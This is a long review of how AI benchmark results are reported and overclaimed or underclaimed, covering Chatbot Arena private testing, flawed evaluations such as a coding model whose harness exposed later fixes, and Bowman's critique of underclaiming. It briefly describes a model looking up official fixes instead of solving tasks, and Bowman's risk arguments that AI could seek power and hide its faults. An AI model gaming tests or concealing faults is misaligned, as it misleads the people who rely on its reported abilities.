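Published scores usually come with too little information to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public records of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each record included basic settings such as temperature and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results, the outside evaluators' records included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' records included none.

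The run records come from a shared repository, and whoever entered a result may have left out some of those settings even if the original announcement gave them. The figures therefore describe only what the repository contains, which may be less than developers disclosed.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That rate may not apply to the other pairs, because evaluators choose which models and tests to repeat. But it shows that the close agreement Epoch AI found on GPQA-Diamond does not hold for all benchmarks.

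Reuel and colleagues counted missing settings but did not count missing error bars. Bean and colleagues' 16.0% figure for statistical reporting comes from papers that introduce benchmarks, not from product announcements.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The software estimates a strength π for every model, such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π<sub>i</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>), and converts the strengths to scores on a scale similar to chess ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and an 11-point lead about 52%.

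*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies tested several unreleased variants under code names and did not have to publish every score. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, but none from academic laboratories. The researchers identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong. The period also included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 launch, which would make Meta's number unusually high.

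Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the developer Cohere, secretly submitted the same Cohere model twice to test how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best score. The model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the two scores were not really different. Both sides are right, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a company that could publish the higher score would still gain about six points on average from luck.

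Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. But Singh and colleagues describe these as the highest and lowest scores the versions obtained, so chance may have contributed more to the gap than this figure implies.

The paper's estimate of how much testing many variants raises a score is less reliable. It gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary, and it estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce that gain, since a rough calculation for the best of 50 equally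 good variants gives about 14 points.

Larger gains require variants that really differ in how much visitors like them. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the leaderboard then helps developers find their best model. It also says that the part of a gain due to luck fades as new visitors vote after the release. Enough new votes would answer the statistical objection, but not Willison's point that hiding the other variants' scores hides useful information about how well a company is building models.

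The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules had been secret. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. But it also promised to add an explicit statement to a future version that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version lacked one. Smaller developers could have known about private testing without knowing that they could enter several models at once.

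### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A company whose models appear more often collects more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use to improve later models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. A single model from one of these companies took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small developer Reka.

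LMArena criticised the paper for putting the share of open models at 8.8%, when LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from definitions. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that are open only in that anyone can download their parameters. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures of examples to see how much the data might help. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard, using an AI judge to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

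| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. This gain is strong evidence that such data helps on similar prompts, but LMArena is right that an AI judge's ratings on 500 fixed prompts are not a score on the live leaderboard. Learning to write answers that people prefer need not help with multiple-choice questions, so the flat MMLU scores do not show that the improvement was superficial.

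The leaderboard also stopped showing many models to visitors. Singh and colleagues found 205 models that had almost disappeared from the contests, while the official list of retired models had 47. Retiring models can distort the ranking because the mix of prompts changes over time. English made up more than 80% of prompts in April 2023 but only about half by January 2025, so the score of a retired model that was good at other languages would understate its ability on the current mix.

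### What the operators changed

The operators adopted some of the paper's recommendations. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to start publishing a list of retired models in June 2025 and all the votes behind the public ranking in July. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, published under the organisation's new name, records two more changes that year. In July, the organisation began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often, which also widened the margins of error. In September, it began marking the score of any model tested privately before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in.

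Developers can still test several variants privately and release only one. Arena's rules as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allow this subject to the system's capacity and say that the results go privately to the developer. An undated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows it. Neither version sets the fixed public limit on variants that Singh and colleagues had asked for or requires developers to disclose the scores of unreleased variants. The new weighting corrects the scores for some models appearing more often than others, but the companies whose models appear most often still collect the most prompts.

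Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public models.

### What rewards a strong result

Long before companies launched chatbots, researchers worried about how their field rewards impressive results. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) described papers that presented guesses as explanations, credited the wrong part of a method for an improvement, used mathematics to impress, or gave technical results names that suggested human abilities. Lipton and Steinhardt took several of these examples from their own work.

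Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that peer review was partly to blame. A reviewer who sees strong scores and weak arguments may accept the paper anyway, because the authors can submit it to another conference without fixing the flaws. Reviewers also value technical novelty, so authors have a reason to credit a new design when careful tuning produced most of the improvement. Lipton recalled an experienced colleague advising him to add equations to a paper because reviewers tend to find them convincing.

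Lipton and Steinhardt label this account of the causes as speculation, and the anecdote is only one person's experience. They cite two studies that offer better evidence for the behaviour itself. Melis and colleagues found that a series of published improvements in language modelling came from better tuning. When they tuned every design in the same way, one that had hardly changed since 1997 did best. A 2009 study of search technology found that papers kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines, so years of reported improvements amounted to little overall progress.

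Outside peer review, the rewards come from customers, journalists and investors. Lipton and Steinhardt report that investors sometimes funded a company based on a single paper and were drawn to research with press coverage. They note that it is hard to tell whether investors' interest caused the exaggeration or followed from it. Chatbot Arena gives clearer evidence because it shows how companies behaved when the rules let them try many variants and publish one. Several companies tried many variants. They may have wanted to top the leaderboard, but they may also have been doing ordinary product testing to choose a final version.

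Checking someone else's score brings few of these rewards, so few people may bother, which would explain why 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have only one reporting party. But cost could also explain the figure, since a full test can be expensive and many of those models and benchmarks are obscure.

Developers also seem to face little penalty for using a criticised benchmark. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that estimate, although the criticism may have deterred some developers from using it.

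Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously the objection that a faster, messier literature may make more progress. They give the example of a famous 2012 paper on image recognition that combined several techniques without testing which ones mattered. Some later proved unnecessary, but the results were so good, and the experiments so expensive, that making everyone wait for the extra tests might not have been worth it.

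## Case reports of claims that went beyond the evidence

People use benchmark results to make four kinds of claim: that a run scored 72%, that the model scores 72%, that it is better than its rival, or that it can reason. Any of these can go beyond the evidence. In the best-known cases, someone made a striking claim and someone else had the data, time and expertise to check it. Nobody has counted the similar claims that went unchecked or that held up, so these cases show how overclaiming happens but not how common it is.

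### Test runs that did not work as described

In January 2026, IQuest-Coder, an open coding model with 40 billion parameters, appeared to beat much larger models on SWE-bench Verified when its developers reported a score of 81.4%. According to The Decoder, a developer known as Xeophon then noticed that the test environment contained each project's complete version history, including changes made after the bug report. The model could therefore look up the official fix instead of writing one.

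The developers reran the benchmark without the later history and lowered the score to 76.2%, a drop of 5.2 points, or 26 of the 500 tasks. Most of the score therefore did not depend on the leak, although The Decoder describes the model as simply reading existing solutions. The original claim still failed at the first statement, because the harness had not worked as described. The developers corrected the score quickly, but the model had already attracted much of its attention.

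A faulty procedure undermined a 2023 claim about GPT-4 far more seriously. In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could meet the graduation requirements in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of 30 MIT courses. They reported that GPT-4, with the right prompts, correctly answered every question in a test set of 288 questions without images.

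GPT-4 first answered each question without examples and graded its own answers from 0 to 5. By this measure it solved 90%. The software then retried only the questions that had received less than full marks. It added worked examples to the prompt, which raised the total to 93%, then asked for step-by-step reasoning (95%), then asked the model to criticise its own answer (97%), and finally told it to answer as various experts (100%).

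The grader had the official answers, so the procedure showed the model when to try again. A student who guesses on four-option questions, and may pick another option after every miss, will score 100% in at most four rounds. Grading errors also raised the total, because a wrong answer marked right counted as solved permanently, while a right answer marked wrong gave the model another attempt.

Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, published a critique within days. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, they write that they began to suspect the data within two hours of opening the paper. According to Wccftech's summary, they found that ten of the questions were unsolvable, so a perfect score should have been impossible. They also found that some of the worked examples in the prompts gave away the answers and that errors in the code garbled other prompts.

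Chowdhuri and colleagues also reran the first step and, with help from outside experts, graded 96 of the answers by hand. About 58% were correct, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Counting all of the rest as correct would raise the total to 68%, still more than four standard errors below the reported 90%. They had not finished checking their grades, so 58% is only a rough estimate, but grading errors are very unlikely to account for the whole difference.

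Iddo Drori, who had posted the paper, withdrew it nine days later. The withdrawal notice mentions only that he did not have permission to release the data or a model trained on them. But three MIT professors among the co-authors wrote, in a statement that Wccftech quotes, that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing of problems that needed correcting. One of the professors also said Drori had wrongly assured him that the course instructors had given permission to use their materials, according to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarizes reporting by the Chronicle of Higher Education.

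The professors' statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." This was also a capability claim, and although it was probably true, discrediting the paper did not prove it. The students' regrading showed that GPT-4 got many questions wrong, but it did not establish what marks GPT-4 would have received in each course.

Later models have come much closer to what the paper claimed. According to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*, MIT concluded that AI can credibly complete most undergraduate assignments. MIT also lists problem sets and take-home exams among the parts of its teaching that AI is upending. The 2023 score was still wrong for the model that Zhang and colleagues tested.

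### A score that belonged to another version

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI said that no other available model had reached 2%. It released o3 in April 2025, and when Epoch AI ran its own test, the model solved about 10%.

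Chance is a poor explanation for the gap of about 15 points. OpenAI used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later version with 290. If these were separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing time, or that the change of problems might have mattered. OpenAI's presentation had mentioned aggressive settings for computing time but did not give the amount. A simpler explanation is that the o3 on sale was a different model from the December one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December model on another benchmark, reported this difference and said that every version of the o3 on sale used less computing power.

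A run of o3 in December may well have scored 25% on FrontierMath, but anyone who took that to be the score of the o3 that customers could use was mistaken. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by publishing a new score for the released model alongside the old one.

Many readers suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers to FrontierMath, because it had paid for the benchmark's development, in secret according to The Decoder, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement and later said that it should have been more open. This arrangement is a good reason to want an independent test, but it is not evidence of such training. The released model was weaker, which can explain the lower score on its own. Later models have passed 25% in Epoch AI's own tests.

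### People as the baseline

Developers often compare a model with people instead of with another model. The human score is then the baseline, and it can be too low for the same reasons as any other baseline.

Microsoft researchers made one of the most carefully argued claims of this kind in March 2018. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced that their system's translations were "at human parity" with those of professionals. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores that human raters gave the two sets of translations.

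Under this definition, almost any two translators would be at parity if the sample were small enough. But Microsoft's sample was fairly large. In the main comparison, each set of translations received at least 1,827 ratings. The best version of the system averaged 69.0 out of 100 and the professionals 68.5. The same test found a significant difference between the professionals and people who had only corrected Google Translate's output, who averaged 67.3. This shows the test could detect small differences, provided the raters could notice them.

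The raters were bilingual crowd workers. Each saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The sentences appeared in random order, without the rest of the article. Hassan and colleagues repeated the evaluation on several samples of sentences in case one was unrepresentative, but all the samples came from the same test set, so repeating the evaluation could not reveal a fault in the set itself. They warned that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects, and they released their data.

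Other researchers used the data within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translation and the human one. The translators compared single sentences in some cases and whole articles in others. They also saw the Chinese text when judging meaning, but saw only the English when judging fluency.

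| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The first row is consistent with Microsoft's result, since even professionals had no significant preference when they judged the meaning of isolated sentences. With whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. Excluding ties, the human translation's share of the choices rose from 46% to 58%, an increase of about 2.5 standard errors. The real uncertainty is larger, because only a handful of translators did all the ratings.

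Some translation errors become obvious only when a reader sees more than one sentence. In a six-sentence story about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent. Raters who saw one sentence at a time had no way to notice the changes.

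Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning, so the original evidence also left out fluency. In the fluency rows, professionals preferred the human translator's English even when judging single sentences.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that only half of the test set's 2,001 sentences came from Chinese news. The other half came from English news that human translators had put into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and should be easier for a machine to translate. In a new evaluation by five raters, the human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's on the sentences from Chinese news, with no significant difference on the others.

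Toral and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Microsoft's own ratings. The human translation led by about five points out of 100 on text from Chinese articles, but the lead disappeared on text from English articles. The evidence for the lead on Chinese articles was borderline, with a p-value of 0.06 in an analysis of all the ratings and below 0.05 in an analysis of those articles alone.

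The results also varied with the type of rater. Of Toral and colleagues' five raters, two were professional translators and three were bilingual researchers in language processing. The professionals saw a clear difference between the human and machine translations, while the researchers' ratings showed no significant difference. But agreement was low among both the professionals (0.25) and the researchers (0.13), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few raters, some of the contrast may reflect individual taste.

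The critics later published a joint reanalysis, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which also found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine translations. They attributed the parity finding to weaknesses in the design of Microsoft's evaluation, although it followed the field's best practice at the time. That practice had worked for comparing poor systems with one another, but it could not support a claim of parity with professional translators.

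The broader claim, that the machine was as good as the human translators, did not hold up. The narrower result, that raters could not tell the two apart on isolated sentences, held up when professionals repeated the test. The organisers of a 2018 translation competition were more cautious about a similar result. Their raters scored an English-to-Czech system significantly above the human translation, but the organisers warned readers not to treat this as evidence of parity. Current language models can read a whole article before translating it, so the 2018 comparisons are poor evidence of how these models would compare with professionals.

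When models passed the human scores on public leaderboards, many people concluded that machines understood language better than humans did. No single paper was responsible for this claim of "superhuman" performance. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores had come from, concentrating on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, and SQuAD, a reading test.

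Humans ranked eighth on SuperGLUE, and the best models beat them on six of the ten tasks. The models answered every test item, but on most tasks the humans answered only some of them, usually 100. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, 100 items were only 3% of the test. The humans scored 89.0%, and the best of the five leading models scored 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 items has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the model's lead is only about one standard error.

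The largest gap is on MultiRC, another reading test, where the best model beat humans by 7.8 points. A small sample does not explain this gap, because four people answered all 166 items. It is unclear how hard they tried or what they were paid, though workers on a different SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have lowered the human scores, which is plausible, but they did not test this by paying people more.

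The scoring sometimes put people at a disadvantage too. In the first version of SQuAD, researchers measured human performance by comparing one person's answer with those of others, so the human score fell when people chose different but equally reasonable phrases. Some answer keys were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key treats it as true that washing your hair with shower gel is bad. A careful reader would lose that point, while a model trained on thousands of similar items may learn the key writers' habits and give the expected answer.

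Declerck and colleagues showed that the comparison was unfair, but not who would have done better in a fair one. Their evidence is stronger against the general claim that models were superhuman at understanding language. People were far ahead in some areas on tests from the same period. On MathQA, a set of mathematical questions in ordinary language, they scored 87%, while the best system scored 54.2%. The specialised models' high scores on SuperGLUE were not enough to support the third or fourth statement.

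OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 and the American bar exam rested on a sounder score. At the model's launch in March 2023, the company announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the source of OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. OpenAI's technical report described its percentiles as conservative but gave no source for this one, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulated exam noted in a footnote that a chart from a recent exam put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. Martínez found a chart consistent with that footnote, from the February 2019 Illinois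 exam, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

The trouble is that most people who take the exam in February have failed it before. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it, and repeaters score much lower than people taking it for the first time. GPT-4's percentile falls as the comparison group gets stronger:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
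|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but the results section gives the 45th. The 48th is the figure for a score of 300. The 15th percentile for written answers is the least reliable number in the table because Martínez assumed that everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half failed the exam, although some of them could have passed with a good multiple-choice score.

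VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject the conclusion that the percentile was overstated. They have a point, since no comparison group is the only correct one and the 90th percentile is about right for February candidates. But OpenAI's announcement referred simply to test-takers, and few readers would have assumed that most of them had already failed the exam.

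Martínez also tested GPT-4 in 50 new runs of the multiple-choice half, and it answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost exactly the 75.7% in the original study. The score on the written half is harder to trust. Some of the original researchers graded it themselves. They were lawyers, but they did not report training as bar examiners or using an official marking scheme, and at first they knew which answers came from GPT-4. They compared its answers with published examples of good answers whose marks are unknown.

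An unreliable essay grade could be too high or too low, and in one respect the original study understated what GPT-4 could do. With a bare prompt, the model answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When Martínez added sample questions with explained answers and used the best settings from the earlier runs, it answered 79.5% correctly. The original score put GPT-4 at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half, and 79.5% would put it at the 87th.

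The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam was fairly safe. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270. GPT-4 had 158 points from the multiple-choice half, so it would have failed only if its written answers deserved fewer than 112 points instead of the 140 they received. Fewer than one in twenty first-time candidates score that low. The third statement, that GPT-4 did better than nine in ten human test-takers, went beyond the evidence. On the fourth, Martínez points out that the exam does not cover the law of any particular state and that its multiple-choice questions are not much like a lawyer's work.

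### Finding solutions and solving problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

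Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, confirmed that the solutions came from the existing literature.

The mistake is one of construct validity, even though no benchmark was involved. Weil treated Bloom's list as a test of whether GPT-5 could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians, but these ten problems tested whether it could find solutions that Bloom had not seen. It did find them, which is useful because old results can be hard to find when their authors used different terms or wrote in another language. A claim that GPT-5 was good at searching the mathematical literature would have been justified. The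 fourth statement failed because Weil described a different ability.

Since then, AI systems have done what Weil's post described, and much more. In 2026 they proved major conjectures that had been open for decades, some with proofs that a computer program can check line by line. Anyone can run the checker, so readers do not have to take the company's word that the proof is correct. Such a proof is much better evidence than a benchmark score or a social media post.

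The 2025 announcement was unjustified whatever later models went on to do, because the evidence at the time was ten successful literature searches. A reader who concluded from them that GPT-5 could solve open problems would have been relying on an error. Machine checking would not have caught this error, because the proofs that GPT-5 found could all have been correct. To support a claim that an AI system solved an open problem, someone also has to search for earlier solutions and record what the system contributed.

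### A claim about hacking that partly held up

Some striking claims partly hold up under outside review. In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Sceptics had reason to question this claim, since calling a product too dangerous to sell freely also advertises how capable it is.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws, by about seven months of progress at the existing trend. It found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

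Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps in an attack, and a model can be much better at turning known flaws into working break-ins without being much better at finding unnoticed ones. Epoch AI's review therefore supports a narrower claim than "a leap in hacking ability". The broader claim may still be true. Epoch AI was judging what had been made public about a model that few outsiders could use, so "unclear" means that the evidence did not settle whether Mythos was better at finding flaws. Concluding that it was no better would also go beyond the evidence.

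## Case reports of claims that understated what models can do

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects cases in which language processing researchers understated what models can do. Bowman names Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity in translation as a clear example of hype, but he thinks peer reviewers already police exaggerated claims of success fairly well and should hold exaggerated claims of failure to the same standard.

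### Old failures cited as current

Bowman's first case begins with a good experiment on SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a program that added a distracting sentence to each passage. The added sentences fooled many of the best systems but did not fool people. The table gives F1 scores for one of those systems and two later ones. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the key, up to a maximum of 100.

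| System | Year | SQuAD | First adversarial version | Second adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the first adversarial version, the gap to a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems" in general, and other widely cited papers used it in a similar way.

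XLNet still lost 20 points to the distracting sentences, compared with 42 for ReasoNet, so a cautious statement that such systems were easily distracted might well have been true in 2020. But the 2017 experiment could not support that statement, because all the systems it tested predated pretraining.

To see how common such delays were, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers, all on pretrained models, from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major conference. Five studied only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018, and none studied a model from after summer 2019. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about its limits was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, the median was two years. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but an unlucky sample is unlikely to explain a gap of years.

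Researchers may study older models because careful analysis takes time and because with these models they can be more confident of reproducing effects that others have seen. This causes problems when a literature review compares the successes of the newest models with the failures of models two generations older. On one SuperGLUE test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model, scored 96%. DeBERTa is similar enough to BERT that researchers could often have run the same analysis on it with little extra effort.

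### An argument about meaning

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only to predict text cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. On one common definition, meaning is the relation between words and things outside language. Text contains only the words, so a model trained only on text has nothing to learn the relation from. Bowman finds the argument convincing on that definition, but not on every definition researchers use.

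A model that lacks meaning by Bender and Koller's definition may still do well at tasks that consist entirely of language. A translation system could build a detailed internal model of how kitchens work from text alone and use it to choose the right word for a pan. By their definition, the system would still be translating without meaning, however good its translations were.

Other researchers cited the argument as if it were an experimental result. In 2020, Utama and colleagues wrote that researchers had found fine-tuned models to be merely better at exploiting biased patterns, citing Bender and Koller. In 2021, Jang and Lukasiewicz used the argument to motivate a new training technique, but the technique still trained the model on text alone, so the argument, if it was valid, still applied.

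Bender and Koller are not to blame for these misuses, and their position is stronger than people who point to high scores tend to think. A high score on a language task cannot refute it, for the same reason that a low score cannot confirm it. It is also a fair warning against concluding from fluent text about pain or the colour red that a model connects those words to the world as people do. However, as Bowman notes, it does not justify strong predictions about models that also learn from images or that receive further training to produce something other than text.

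### Tests made only of mistakes

Some researchers build test sets adversarially. They ask people to write questions while a model answers them, reward the writers for finding mistakes, and keep only the questions the model gets wrong. The model therefore scores zero on the finished test, whatever its ability.

Suppose writers produce 2,000 ordinary questions and the target model answers 95% of them correctly. The test consists of the 100 questions it missed. Three other models then take the same test:

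| Model | Score on all 2,000 questions | Mistakes among the 100 kept | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 95% | 100 | 0% |
| Equally good, with unrelated mistakes | 95% | 5 | 95% |
| Better, with mistakes like the target's | 97% | 60 | 40% |
| Worse, with mostly different mistakes | 90% | 40 | 60% |

The 90% model beats the 97% model because it shares fewer mistakes with the target, so the test mostly measures how much a model resembles the target. A new model that scores 60% where the old one scored zero may be better or just different.

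One could also collect a test set adversarially against a person. Careful readers often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and a test made only of items on which a given reader differed from the majority would give that reader a score of zero. In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls adversarial collection "unfixably broken" as a way of making benchmarks.

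Building a test from questions a model got wrong also raises the share of flawed questions. If the answer key is wrong on 20 of the 2,000 questions and the target model answers those 20 correctly, they are all marked as mistakes and end up in the 100-question test. The share of wrong keys then rises from 1% to 20% unless somebody rechecks the questions. OpenAI used the same effect to find unfair tests in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

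Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that ordinary benchmarks had become too easy, since unreliable and biased systems scored very highly on them. But they argue that adversarial tests only hide the abilities that a benchmark should measure. Bowman still sees good uses for adversarial questions, such as finding a model's errors, training it to improve, or comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

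Papers that quote scores from adversarial tests often leave out how the tests were made. Bowman found one that used such scores to claim that language models ignore negation, and another that used them to claim that numerical reasoning is difficult for models. Both claims may have been true at the time, but low scores on questions chosen to produce low scores were not evidence for them.

### Why understatement does harm, and why it happens

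Bowman gives several reasons to take underclaiming seriously. The simplest is that researchers who are wrong about their systems will spend time on problems that do not exist and lose the trust of funders, journalists and companies.

His second reason concerns abuses that are already happening. Companies use language systems to screen job applications and moderate content, and these systems often show bias by race or gender. A critic may hope to discourage their use by saying that they do not really understand language. But a company that sees the system doing what it wants has little reason to believe this. It may then ignore the critic's accurate warning about bias, which can harm the people being judged even when the system works well for the company.

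Third, understatement leaves people unprepared for stronger systems. Bowman expected progress over the coming decades to cause upheaval in education, medicine and law, and to make mass surveillance and misinformation more effective. He also set out arguments for catastrophic risk, none of which he thought conclusive: very capable AI could make the organisations that own it unaccountable, pursue badly specified goals, seek power as a means to almost any goal, and hide its faults because nobody can read its inner workings directly. He argued that technical and political preparation has to start years in advance, and that nobody will start it if researchers keep reporting that the technology does not work.

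Much of this is prediction. For instance, Bowman gives no example of a company that dismissed a warning about bias because the critic had understated what its system could do. The argument about preparation looks stronger in hindsight, since models improved much faster than "decades" suggests.

Bowman suggested that researchers understate results largely to counteract hype. Some readers of an early draft agreed that the papers he criticised were wrong but thought ordinary academic incentives explained the errors better. One of those papers described a weakness in existing models to introduce a method that fixed it, and a team trying to dampen enthusiasm would be unlikely to announce a breakthrough in the same paragraph. Another was a broad review that seemed to have copied an old description without checking whether it was still true, and academics do both of these things in fields with no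 hype.

A second reader gave the example of Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgements. Its developers reported 91% accuracy for Delphi and 52% for GPT-3, but GPT-3 reached about 84% with a better prompt and a few examples. Bowman replied that this account sounded right and that his own was somewhat too charitable. If the readers are correct, much underclaiming is another form of the weak-baseline problem, since the understated model is the one the author wants to beat.

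### School mathematics with irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a well-known negative result from Apple, tested 25 models on new versions of school word problems from GSM8K, which many models had probably seen in training. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They showed each model eight worked examples before it answered.

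Further versions of the problems included one or two extra conditions, or a remark that should not affect the answer. In one problem with such a remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

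| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

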